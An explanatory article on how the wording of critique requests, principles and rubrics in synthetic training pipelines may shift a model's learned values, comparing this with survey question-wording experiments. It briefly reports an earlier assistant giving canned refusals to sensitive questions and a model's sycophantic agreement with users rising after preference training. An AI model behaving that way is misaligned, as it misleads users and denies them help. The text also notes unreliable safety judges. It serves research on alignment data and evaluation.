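# How the wording of critique instructions changes the values in synthetic training data

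## How written instructions become training data

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes or labels and a developer then uses to train another model or a later version of the same one. The developer steers this work with instructions in ordinary language. For example, the developer might ask a model to find what is harmful in a response and rewrite it, or to pick the less harmful of two responses. The developer reuses the same few sentences in thousands or even millions of requests, so their wording, and not only their intended meaning, could influence what the finished model treats as good behaviour.

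How much an instruction's phrasing matters, apart from its meaning, has to be measured. Survey researchers face the same question when two versions of a questionnaire item get different answers. For language models, most of the direct evidence concerns instructions for judging responses. Few experiments randomise the wording of critique instructions.

### The Constitutional AI pipeline

The practice began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, typically tens of thousands of them, and a model learns from their choices. Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, so they wrote a short list of principles and a few worked examples instead. Each principle states what a response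 should or should not be like, and the full set is the constitution.

Their pipeline starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, so it will usually comply with a harmful request. The researchers give it a red-team prompt, which is written to bait a model into producing harmful output. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The pipeline then adds a critique request, an instruction to find fault with the response. This one begins "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful" and goes on to list other faults. The same model writes a critique noting that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. A revision request then tells the model to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the model now advises against the hacking.

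Only the user's prompt and the revised answer go into the training set, so a critique request can affect the data only through the revision that follows it. For the largest models, Bai and colleagues found that revisions were about as harmless without any critique. The revised answer has the same format as the original, so it can be critiqued and revised again. The researchers ran this cycle four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 pairs of critique and revision requests at random. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model (continued its training) on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

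The second half of the pipeline produces labels. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt. A judge, a model that compares or scores responses, reads the conversation, one principle and the two responses, marked A and B. The researchers record the probability the judge gives to each letter. The result is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which is preferred. In the basic version, the label keeps the probabilities, so one pair might be labelled 60 to 40 and another 95 to 5. Rewording a principle could therefore change the training data even if the same response in every pair still gets the higher probability.

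A reward model then learns from the pairs. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) calls it a "preference model" and describes it as a model that assigns a numerical score to any output of another AI system. Training pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the other. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to produce high-scoring responses. Many later pipelines instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the assistant on the preference pairs themselves, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

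Human-written text enters this pipeline at several points. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a model generated 140,335 more in the same style, for a total of 182,831. There are far fewer instructions. Dividing the paper's totals by the number of instruction versions gives the average amount of data each version affects.

| Human-written text | Versions | Reach of one version |
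|---|---|---|
| Critique request with its revision request | 16 | about 45,700 revisions |
| Worked examples of critiques and revisions | 1 set | all 731,324 revisions |
| Principle for comparing two responses | 16 | about 11,400 labels |
| Fixed frame around the comparison question | 1 | all 182,831 labels |

These averages are too low for critique requests, because each round starts from the text the previous round produced. With four independent draws, any given request is applied to about 23% of the prompts at least once. The labels also have a wider effect, because the reward model trained on them scored responses to prompts that no judge had labelled, including 491,142 additional red-team prompts.

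### What developers do now

Much of the newer work replaces the one-line principle with a rubric, a longer set of written criteria that a judge applies to a response. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the judge scores the response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object, except that a constitution covers every prompt while a rubric may cover just one. They also note that a rubric's wording and format can affect the scores.

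If every prompt has its own rubric, a model has to write the rubrics, but it still follows instructions written by people. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a shared template that a model uses to write every criterion for every prompt. The template tells the model to break each user prompt into criteria that a judge can mark yes, partly or no, and a module for the type of task is inserted into it.

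*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss family of open models, gives an unusually clear picture of the scale at which written rubrics are applied, because the developers published both the prompts and the data. They had 24 models answer each user prompt. A judge from the Qwen3 family then scored the answers, 6,235,908 in all, from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Each criterion had its own rubric, and the judge applied each rubric to nearly every answer. The developers averaged the four scores and took the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest as rejected, which produced 245,898 preference pairs for DPO. For the smaller of the two released models, they had a judge score fresh responses during training instead of using this fixed dataset, and the judge used only the helpfulness rubric. The run's settings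 (242,688 prompts with 12 responses each) imply that this one rubric was used for about 2.9 million scores.

The smaller model also went through a stage that used a direct descendant of the 2022 critique request. A judge reads a response together with the developers' charter of values and writes one or two sentences on how the response could follow the charter better. Nobody rewrites the response. Instead, a copy of the model receives the feedback along with the prompt and assigns new probabilities to the words of the original response. Training then moves the model, which receives only the prompt, towards those probabilities. The stage used 8,354 prompts with 16 responses to each, and one feedback template shaped the training signal for roughly 120,000 responses. The developers tuned that template by hand over successive runs, guided by benchmark results and the previous run's responses,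 so they evidently expected its text to matter. But such tuning changes wording and meaning together, so it can't show what either contributed.

Constitutions have also grown longer. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants from its model Claude. Claude uses the document to produce synthetic training data, including model responses and rankings of possible responses. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that the 2026 revision has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In that study, one Claude model used the text to generate, rewrite and score a whole training corpus. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a constitution in three successive steps: a model writes documents that describe its rules, the researchers keep only answers that are consistent with it, and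 a judge checks new answers against it to supply the reward. Companies outside the big laboratories also use the method. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report aligning open models with custom constitutions at various stages of training for the information company Thomson Reuters.

Any one sentence in a 34,000-token document presumably has less influence than a one-line principle did in 2022, but the same doesn't hold for the short instruction that accompanies the document. *Apertus* (2025) describes a judge prompt for the first Apertus models that consisted of the full charter followed by one instruction on how to score a response. That instruction applies to every response the judge scores, whichever part of the charter is relevant.

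### Values as something to count

An observer can count which responses a pipeline kept, which it preferred, and which it rewrote and in what direction. These patterns are a dataset's values, though not in the sense that a person has values. If a filter discards most answers that engage with a risky question, the share of refusals in the remaining data goes up. The effect of a revision step can be measured by the proportion of answers it altered and by what it removed from them. A developer can also turn revisions into preference pairs, with the rewritten answer preferred over the original, and the pairs then favor whatever changes the revisions made.

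The honesty rubric in *Apertus 1.5* shows how a written instruction becomes a preference. It gives four points to a correct but unconfident response and five to a correct and confident one, so when two answers are both correct, the one that hedges less is preferred. Whether this is a good rule is debatable. Its effect is easy to check, in principle, by counting how often the preferred response in a pair is the more confident one.

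The selection rule also determines how much a small change in scores can affect the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model family, found that a large contrast between the preferred and rejected responses is critical for gains from DPO. The Apertus rule of taking the best and worst of 24 answers produces such a contrast. About 87% of the preferred responses scored 4.9 or higher, and about 97% of the rejected ones scored below two. A rewording that moved scores by a few tenths of a point could hardly swap the two responses in such a pair, but it could easily change which of several near-perfect answers is preferred, and with it the tone or degree of caution that the model learns.

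Values can also enter preference data without any instruction. Half of the 250,000 single-turn pairs used to train Olmo 3 were built with a heuristic, without a judge or a principle. The heuristic took the preferred response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users at each stage of its training. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed elevated through reinforcement learning. Training on the heuristic pairs alone led to more of this agreement than training on the pairs that a GPT model had judged. A skew in the finished data is therefore poor evidence about the wording of an instruction. To isolate the effect of the wording, an experimenter has to keep the prompts and candidate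 responses fixed and change only how the instruction is worded.

### A change of wording and a change of meaning

Developers often rewrite their instructions, and most of those rewrites change what they are asking for. Kundu and colleagues compared principles that target specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, with a single principle that amounts to "do what's best for humanity". The reward model trained on the general principle discouraged the traits well, but slightly less well than the one trained on the specific principles. The two constitutions differ in meaning, so a judge could correctly give different labels under them. Bai and colleagues also changed the meaning of their principles when they described "simply rewriting" them to discourage preachy or accusatory responses, because the new versions contain a criterion that the old ones lacked.

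Two phrasings are equivalent wordings if they ask for the same judgement, so a consistent judge should give the same answer to both. If the labels differ by more than the judge's ordinary inconsistency, the phrasing caused a difference that the developer did not choose.

The first of two running examples of this distinction compares two wordings of a principle for a judge, "choose the less harmful response" and "choose the more harmless response". Logically, the less harmful of two responses is also the more harmless. Both forms occur in the 2022 constitution, where six of the 16 comparison principles call for the less harmful response and five use the word "harmless" instead. Comparing these principles can't isolate the effect of wording, however, because they also differ in other ways. For instance, one adds politeness and another adds suitability for families.

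The other example compares two critique requests that are not quite equivalent, "identify how this response is harmful" and "say whether this response is harmful and, if so, how". Both call for the same critique when the response is harmful. But if the response is harmless, the first wording assumes a fault that isn't there, and a compliant critic may invent one. If it does, the revision request then prompts a rewrite of an answer that needed no changes. Any difference between the two versions should therefore show up mainly on harmless and borderline responses.

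Real pipelines have used both styles. Of the 16 critique requests from 2022, five ask for the "ways" in which a response is or may be harmful or objectionable, while eight ask whether it is. LangChain's *PRINCIPLES*, a list in a public software library for building applications on language models, reproduces all 16, including the misprint "precedings response". It adds 38 critique requests on matters such as evidence and reasoning, 37 of which begin with "Discuss whether". The newer style may well be safer, but a developer who takes requests from both parts of the list mixes two styles of question, and any difference between the resulting revisions will reflect the style as well as the topic.

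The choice between "harmful" and "harmless" had come up even earlier, when people were the judges. Anthropic's previous assistant often answered sensitive questions with canned refusals. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues suggest that one cause may have been asking crowdworkers to pick the more harmful response at each step of a conversation, rather than the more harmless one. They report no test of this possibility. Their main explanation is that the earlier instructions had asked only for harmlessness, and evasive answers are harmless.

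## What split-ballot experiments found about survey questions

Donald Rugg published the best-known survey experiment on question wording in 1941. Interviewers asked half of a sample of Americans, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" They asked the other half whether the United States should forbid such speeches. In the first group, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second group would forbid them. Logically, anyone who would not allow the speeches should be willing to forbid them, so the two percentages should have been about equal.

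### Why the halves have to be random

Rugg's test was a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample get different wordings of one question. Frankovic lists several easy ways to randomise the wording in *Forbid Or Allow?*, a column she wrote as director of surveys at CBS News. An interviewer can alternate the wordings or flip a coin, and in a telephone survey the choice can depend on whether the last digit of the number is odd or even.

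People's opinions of a speech depend on their age, politics, schooling and much else. Random assignment spreads these differences roughly evenly over the two halves, even those nobody recorded, so the halves differ systematically only in the wording they heard. Comparing a spring poll that said "allow" with an autumn poll that said "forbid" would not isolate the effect of the wording, because opinion might have changed over the summer. With 500 people in each half, chance alone could still produce a gap of about six percentage points, but is very unlikely to produce one of 21.

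A split-ballot experiment can show that answers depend on the form of a question, but it usually can't show which form comes closer to what people think. Kalton and Schuman (1982) explain why in their review of the field, *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, by separating questions of fact from questions of opinion. Researchers can check factual answers against records, which is how they learned that more people claim to have voted than election returns allow, but they have no such records for opinions. An AI judge of harmlessness poses the same difficulty. If two wordings of a principle produce different labels, a developer can't tell from the difference alone which labels to train on.

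### Forbidding and not allowing

Later surveys have replicated Rugg's result, but not for every question. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, repeated his question in December 1983 and found a gap of 18.6 points. According to Frankovic, 19% of respondents in the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, and 32% said it should not allow them. But the wording made almost no difference in that year's question about a speech by an admitted communist, which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow.

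Bregje Holleman's 1999 meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, pooled all the forbid/allow experiments since 1940. People answered "no" to "forbid" more often than they answered "yes" to "allow". The average effect was large, but its size varied hugely between experiments. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) explain in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* that, with such variation, most new experiments would show the effect, at very different sizes, and some would show the opposite.

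Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attributed the difference between answers to forbid and allow questions to indifferent respondents, who endorse neither action and so say "no" to whichever one the interviewer names. They supported this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, tested whether the verb changes the opinion a person calls to mind or only how the person turns that opinion into a yes or a no. Holleman examined how answers to forbid and allow questions about the environment and ethnic groups correlated. Both kinds of question measured the same attitude, but the verb affected how respondents mapped it onto the available answers.

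Part of the reason is that "yes, forbid it" sounds extreme, so people with moderate views avoid it. After ten further experiments, Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, concluded that answers to "allow" questions also have less definite meanings than answers to "forbid" questions, which makes "allow" the less uniform measure. Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, fitted a model to both the answers and the response times, and traced the asymmetry to a higher threshold for responding to "forbid".

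If something similar happens in an AI judge, the judge could assess two responses the same way under "less harmful" and "more harmless" and still reach different verdicts. Surveys offer little help in predicting the direction of the difference. The closest human experiments are probably those of Kamoen and colleagues, because their respondents were judging texts. In each of 12 studies, people read a text and rated it on a positive scale ("personal"), a negative one ("impersonal") or one that ran between the two. For five of the 13 adjective pairs tested, people rated the text more favourably when the question used the negative word, and the effect held across the studies. People rated a text as more personal when asked how impersonal it was, by 0.59 points on a scale of about seven. The effect also appeared for "simple" and "complicated", but not for "clear" and "unclear". Earlier work on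 word pairs other than "forbid" and "allow" had more often found the reverse, a tendency to say yes to both versions.

### Statements, lists and missing options

That tendency to say yes, which survey researchers call acquiescence, is a particular problem for questions that ask whether people agree with a statement. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose experiments in the 1970s became the core of the field, gave some respondents the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. Others got the statement with "individuals" and "social conditions" swapped. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6% of the first group agreed that individuals were more to blame, but only 43.2% of the second group disagreed that social conditions were. A majority of each group, or close to it, must therefore have agreed with the statement they were given, even though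 the two statements were opposites.

Researchers can also detect acquiescence by comparing the agree-disagree form with a forced choice, "which is more to blame, individuals or social conditions?" Krosnick and Schuman report four such comparisons between 1975 and 1982. The share blaming individuals was 12 to 24 points higher when people only had to agree with a statement. A critique request that asserts a fault and asks for details resembles the agree-disagree form, though a model may go along with it for quite different reasons.

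Supplying a list of answers has even larger effects. Schuman and Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job, with or without a card showing five options. With the card, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Without it, 21.3% gave an answer that fell into the closest category, and nearly 60% of all answers fell outside the five options. In case the card was badly made, the researchers drew up a new list from people's unprompted answers and ran the experiment twice more. The new options still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the two versions of the question still gave different percentages for the options they shared. Any rubric is a list in this sense, and so is the critique request quoted from the 2022 constitution, which names a series of possible faults.

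Survey answers depend partly on which options a question leaves out. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them, and 30% of respondents gave an opinion anyway. When the question explicitly offered "no opinion" as an answer, the figure fell to 10% or less. On ordinary topics, asking first whether people had an opinion raised the share who said they had none by about 20 to 25 points. Offering a middle position has a similar effect. In a 1976 experiment on penalties for using marijuana, adding "about the same as they are now" to "more strict" and "less strict" raised the share giving that answer by 13 points. In a critique request, the equivalent option is permission to report no fault.

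Some added options, however, have little effect. "Would you favour a law" and "would you favour or oppose a law" get nearly identical answers, although the second mentions the other side. Answers often shift when the question includes an argument for the other side, but it may then be offering people a different choice. The word "whether" in a critique request could therefore have little effect by itself.

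The way a question is asked can change factual answers as well as opinions. Kalton and Schuman describe a telephone survey that asked about family income in steps. Some interviewers started at $5,000 and worked upwards until the respondent said no. Others started at $25,000 and worked downwards until the respondent said yes. The share reporting an income of $15,000 or more was 37.5% with the first method and 63.7% with the second. Nearby questions can also change factual answers. In a survey of crime victims, a random half of the adults first answered questions about their attitudes to crime and the police. They then reported about 20% more personal crimes than the other half. The attitude questions may have helped people remember crimes, or made them more eager to give the answers the interviewer seemed to want.

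### Loaded labels

The best evidence on loaded names comes from the General Social Survey, which has asked since 1973 whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. From 1984 it gave randomly chosen groups of respondents different names for 11 of these spending areas. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) combined 15 surveys with about 29,300 respondents. Here are seven of the pairs of names, with the difference in the share of respondents who said "too little".

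| Original wording | Alternative | Original minus alternative, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | +7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 |
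| Improving and protecting the environment | The environment | −1.3 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

Many changes of wording hardly matter; five of the 11 pairs, including the last two here, differed by 1.3 points or less. When wording does matter, its effect can be very stable. The welfare gap stayed between 38 and 47 points in all 15 surveys. The crime gap shrank in later years. Smith suggests, though he had no way to test it, that as crime fell during the 1990s, more people may have noticed that "the rising crime rate" was false. The phrase assumes that crime is rising, much as "identify how this response is harmful" assumes that the response is harmful.

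The largest gaps in the table come from pairs of wordings that a strict reader would not accept as equivalent, so they are a poor guide to how far a judge's labels will move when the meaning stays the same. *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) treats "welfare" and "poor" as a change of words with no obvious change of meaning. But Smith also argues that "welfare" brings to mind waste and bureaucracy, and he notes that it names a programme while "the poor" names a problem. Someone could consistently want to help the poor and dislike the programme. Similarly, "solving the problems of the big cities" promises a result that "assistance" doesn't. The forbid and allow wordings are closer to equivalent, and their gaps range from zero to about 20 points.

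### Did weakly held opinions move more?

When people answer questions about laws they don't know, they give what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which are opinions produced on the spot because an interviewer has asked. These answers suggested a general explanation for wording effects. Wording should strongly affect the answers of people who have never thought about a subject, because they have little else to go on, and should not affect the answers of people with firm convictions. Pollsters repeated this idea from the 1940s onwards, but for a long time almost nobody tested it.

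Krosnick and Schuman tested whether question wording has more effect on people with weaker views, using 27 experiments in American telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. They gave random halves of each sample different versions of a question, then asked everyone how certain they were of their view, how strongly they felt or how much the issue mattered to them. The gap between answers to the two versions was wider among people with weaker views in 15 of the 31 tests and narrower in 16.

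On Rugg's question in 1983, the gap was 17.0 points among people who were very certain and 18.9 among those who found the issue difficult. In a repeat four months later, with a five-point answer scale, the gap was 21.7 points among people with intense feelings and almost zero among the rest, the opposite of what everyone had expected. Only the experiments with a middle option matched the prediction. When the question on marijuana penalties offered one, 23.2% more of the people with weaker feelings chose it, compared with 9.5% more of those with strong feelings. The other two experiments of this type showed the same pattern.

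One of the failures shows the risk of relying on a single experiment. In August 1979, support for legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children depended on whether people had just answered a question about a serious defect in the baby. Question order changed support by 28.1 points among people who found the issue difficult and by 10.1 points among the very certain, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Three attempts to reproduce that difference found order effects of nearly equal size in the two groups.

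Holleman's meta-analysis linked the size of the forbid/allow gap to features of the question, such as the complexity of the issue, and Holleman took this as a sign that the strength of attitudes matters after all. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger experiment on a website that helped voters in the Dutch city of Utrecht compare their views with the parties'. Across 31,112 users, statements with a negative such as "ban" or "not" led to different answers from their positive counterparts, mainly among less politically sophisticated users. This result may not conflict with Krosnick and Schuman's, because the Utrecht study measured sophistication by education and interest in politics, whereas Krosnick and Schuman relied on what people said about the strength of their own opinions.

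The survey evidence is too mixed to support the assumption that rewording a principle will change an AI judge's choice only when two responses are nearly tied. The assumption may be correct, but an experiment to test it would have to include clear cases as well as borderline pairs.

### Percentages and relations

Experienced survey analysts learned to distrust single percentages and to put more trust in comparisons between groups who answered the same version of a question. Suppose "forbid" lowers opposition to a speech by 20 points among both men and women. The national level of opposition will then depend on the verb, but the difference between men and women will be the same with either verb. Schuman and Presser named this assumption "form-resistant correlation". Krosnick and Alwin's *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* defines it as the assumption that the relations between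 variables should stay the same whichever method of measurement the researcher uses.

Kalton and Schuman judged that the assumption was often reasonable but sometimes false. When Schuman and Presser filtered out people with no opinion, the relations between opinions and background characteristics barely changed. The balance of opinion among those who remained also barely changed in most cases. But some relations between one opinion and another changed, becoming stronger in one case and weaker in another. In the experiment on jobs, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement only when the interviewer showed the card.

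Changing the label from "welfare" to "the poor" in questions about spending left some relations between answers almost the same and reversed another. Gerald Wright had argued in 1977 that "welfare" was a code word for racism. Smith doubted this and tested it by comparing answers on spending with answers to 20 questions about race. The average association was almost the same for the two labels (0.228 for "welfare" and 0.237 for "the poor" in 1984, on a scale where zero means no relation), even though the labels produced very different levels of support. But the label did change the direction of the relation with views on taxes. In 1984, people who opposed more spending on welfare were more likely than others to call their taxes too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor were less likely to. An analyst who had only one version of the question would have drawn the wrong conclusion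 about the other.

Developers of training data depend on both percentages and relations. If one wording of a rubric makes a judge score every response half a point lower, the best and worst of 24 answers stay the same, and so does the preference pair. But a filter that keeps only responses above a fixed score would discard more of them. A wording that lowers the scores of some kinds of response more than others, such as blunt ones or those that discuss a risk openly, is a harder case. It would also change the ranking, and therefore what the trained model learns to prefer.

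### Whether language models show the same effects

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families for five known survey effects, including acquiescence and the forbid/allow asymmetry. They altered real opinion-poll questions to trigger each effect. For comparison, they also made versions with typos or scrambled letters, which don't change people's answers. Each model answered each version 50 times.

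No model matched the human pattern on all five effects. Some models' answers shifted significantly in the opposite direction from people's, and all nine models' answers changed in response to at least some of the misspellings. Further training on human preferences made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to the changes that sway people and, on the whole, more sensitive to the misspellings. In seven of the nine models, the model's uncertainty about a question was unrelated to how far its answers shifted.

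These models are now several generations old, so the specific numbers are out of date. The test also had a flaw that using newer models wouldn't fix. One of its forbid/allow pairs asks in one version whether voting is a privilege that can be limited, and in the other whether it is a fundamental right that "should not be forbidden in any way". These versions differ in much more than the verb, so a model might answer them differently because it understood the difference in meaning.

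Another complication with giving famous experiments to language models is that the models have probably read about them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) examined this with classic psychology experiments, though not with survey wording. Each task had two versions, one that named the experiment in the prompt and one that presented it as routine work. In the conformity experiment, several scripted participants give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the subject replies, and about 37% of human answers go along with them. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never went along when the experiment was unnamed, but did so 83.3% of the time when it was named. In some of those replies, it stated the correct answer before giving the group's answer instead. Two Llama models hardly conformed in either version.

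Framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses, showed a similar pattern in gpt-oss-120B, with a difference between the frames of 2 points without the name and 62 with it. Other effects did not depend on the name. An irrelevant number in the prompt did not affect the model's estimates of facts it had learned, but almost completely determined its estimates of invented quantities. Money already spent, which strongly influences people's choices, never influenced the model's.

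Bose points out that the name may work as an instruction, since a model can infer from "conformity experiment" what a participant is supposed to do. All the results except the conformity ones come from a single model. They still cast doubt on any test that puts Rugg's own question to a model, because a 21-point gap might come from sensitivity to the verb or from training on 80 years of writing about that gap. It is safer to test with wordings and responses from the developer's own pipeline, in prompts that don't mention what the experiment is about.

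The split-ballot design also works for models, because it assumes nothing about how a respondent arrives at an answer. The experimenter only has to assign the wordings at random and keep everything else the same. Models also allow a stricter version that is difficult with people, in which the same judge assesses the same pair of responses under both wordings with no memory of having seen it before. The effects found in people are useful only as a list of things to vary: a built-in claim, a missing option, a loaded noun, a positive or negative adjective. They can't be used to predict the size of an effect in a model, or even its direction. Tests on models should also include changes that people don't notice, such as typos.

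## Writing versions of an instruction that ask for the same judgement

A split-ballot experiment on an AI judge needs at least two versions of an instruction. The experimenter can't tell from the number of changed labels whether the judge reacted to the phrasing or to a difference in meaning, so they have to compare the instructions before running the experiment.

### Kinds of rewrite

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) give a useful classification of changes to a policy's wording. They studied judges that read a written safety policy and the record of an AI agent's actions, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". They kept the record fixed and rewrote the policy to see how much its phrasing matters. Most of the examples below are their rewrites of one clause, "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The last row adds a kind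 of change missing from their list.

| What changes | Rewritten clause | Same judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." | Yes |
| Synonyms | "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." | Intended |
| Position of the exception | "When proper authorization has been verified, sharing of private information is acceptable", followed by a sentence that makes any other sharing a violation | Intended |
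| Strength of obligation | "The agent should avoid sharing private information without reasonable indication of authorization." | No |
| Order of presentation | A sentence on what counts as appropriate handling, then one on what counts as unsafe | Not in borderline cases |
| Positive or negative form | "The agent must keep private information to itself unless it has verified authorization." | Depends on the words |

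Weng and colleagues treat rewrites that change syntax, swap synonyms or move an exception as equivalent, provided that people have checked each one. They change strength and order to make small, deliberate shifts in meaning.

Their examples show how hard it is to change one thing at a time. In the synonym example, "consent" replaces "authorization", but a court can authorise the release of someone's records without that person's consent. The version that puts the exception first says that authorised sharing is acceptable, while the original only forbids unauthorised sharing, so another rule could still forbid authorised sharing. The version with the weaker obligation also lowers the standard of evidence by replacing "verified" with "reasonable indication". If a judge's verdicts changed under that version, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

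Moving an exception is the most debatable entry. Weng and colleagues argue that a policy is a decision rule in which the order of clauses implies no priority, so a judge that applies the whole policy should reach the same verdict. They accept that putting an exception first may draw more attention to the obligation, and they repeated one analysis without these rewrites. They treat order of presentation differently because, when the evidence is incomplete, a policy that begins with what is safe can favour a different verdict from one that begins with what is unsafe.

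The positive and negative forms of an instruction can ask for exactly the same thing, as in "must be free of false statements" and "must not contain false statements", but usually they don't. For example, "be kind" demands more than "don't insult anyone". *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that positively framed principles about behaviour matched human preferences better than negatively framed ones, but that models fine-tuned with a constitution performed well on the negative principles and struggled with the positive ones. These results make the form worth varying. However, a list of positive principles and a list of negative ones will normally cover different behaviour, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of phrasing.

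Weng and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a review date. Like the typos in tests of survey questions, these details should make no difference.

### Having people certify a rewrite

Most developers would probably settle the question of equivalence by reading the two versions and trusting their impression. Weng and colleagues used a stricter procedure. A language model that was not among the judges wrote the rewrites, and a program rejected any that were identical to the original, much longer or shorter, or missing the words for the verdict. Three people then compared each rewrite with the original on six points:

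- **Force:** whether the obligation is as strong (must, should or may).
- **Scope:** whether the policy covers the same behaviour.
- **Exceptions:** whether the same exceptions apply under the same conditions.
- **Burden of proof:** whether the same party has to justify itself.
- **Default rule:** whether the verdict is the same when it is unclear if a condition holds.
- **Threshold:** whether an action has to be equally serious to count as unsafe.

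The annotators rated each point as "preserved", "weakened" or "broken". They gave their overall opinion only afterwards, so that a general impression would not influence the six ratings. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators marked all six points as preserved. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97% passed the first time. The researchers generated new versions of the rest and sent them back to the same annotators until those passed too.

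Another figure weakens the assurance that unanimity on 18 ratings provides. The annotators also rated rewrites that were meant to change the strength of the obligation or the order of presentation, and they marked 30% of these as preserving all six points. Weng and colleagues read this as a success, because the other 70% had changed in meaning as planned. But in the 30%, either the rewriting model failed to make the change or the annotators overlooked it. If they overlooked it, they may also have missed accidental changes in the certified rewrites, such as the one from "authorization" to "consent".

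Certifying a rewrite also takes more work when the policy is longer. The main policy in this study had six criteria. Certifying a rewrite of a 34,000-token constitution would be a large project, but certifying new versions of the short instruction that accompanies it would not.

### Adding a stricter and a more lenient version

A judge that ignores its instruction passes every test of equivalent wordings, because rewording the instruction doesn't change its labels. The experiment therefore needs a positive control, a change to the instruction that should alter the labels, to show that it can detect an effect.

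Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient version of their policy covering the same six kinds of behaviour. Under the strict version, sharing user data with a third party is unsafe unless the user has explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient version, it is unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or if the disclosure causes significant harm. When in doubt, the judge should answer "unsafe" under the strict policy and lean towards "safe" under the lenient one. Switching from strict to lenient should therefore change many verdicts from unsafe to safe and hardly any the other way, and it did so with every judge they tested.

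Judges don't always follow a change of criteria so well. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 health conversations in which the researchers reversed the meaning of the rubric but left the conversation and the response unchanged. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for responses from Gemma and 32.2% for responses from Llama. These figures may somewhat understate how well the judge follows criteria, because a small language model wrote the reversed criteria and they were not always exact negations. For example, a response that doesn't mention seeing a doctor fails both "advises the user to see a doctor" and "advises the user not to see a doctor". Even so, a judge with results like these could seem stable under rewording only because it doesn't follow the criteria closely.

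When a judge compares two responses, the control has to change which harms count, because there is no threshold between safe and unsafe to adjust. A strict version of "choose the less harmful response" could include minor and unlikely harms, and a lenient one only serious and likely harms. If one response has a minor fault and the other has none, a judge given the strict version should favour the faultless response. A judge given the lenient version has no harm-based reason to prefer either, so its choices should move towards an even split.

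### The first version of JudgeSense

Even careful researchers can treat instructions as equivalent when they aren't. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured in *JudgeSense* whether judges give the same verdict when the same request is worded differently. They withdrew their first version after review and have published a frank account of its flaws.

One error was a template with reversed polarity. Other templates asked whether a statement was correct, but this one asked whether the response contained factual errors and told the judge to answer "no" if it was accurate. A judge that considered a response accurate would rightly answer "yes" to the other templates and "no" to this one, and the scoring program recorded the difference as a changed judgement. The error was noticed because the rate of these apparent changes was nearly the same for every judge. Judges differ in most respects, so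 a rate that barely varies between them is likely to be caused by the test.

The other error hid instability. The benchmark put the correct text first in every comparison between two texts, so a judge that always answered "A" would have scored perfectly on both accuracy and consistency. Most judges did get perfect consistency scores. The rebuilt benchmark presents every pair in both orders.

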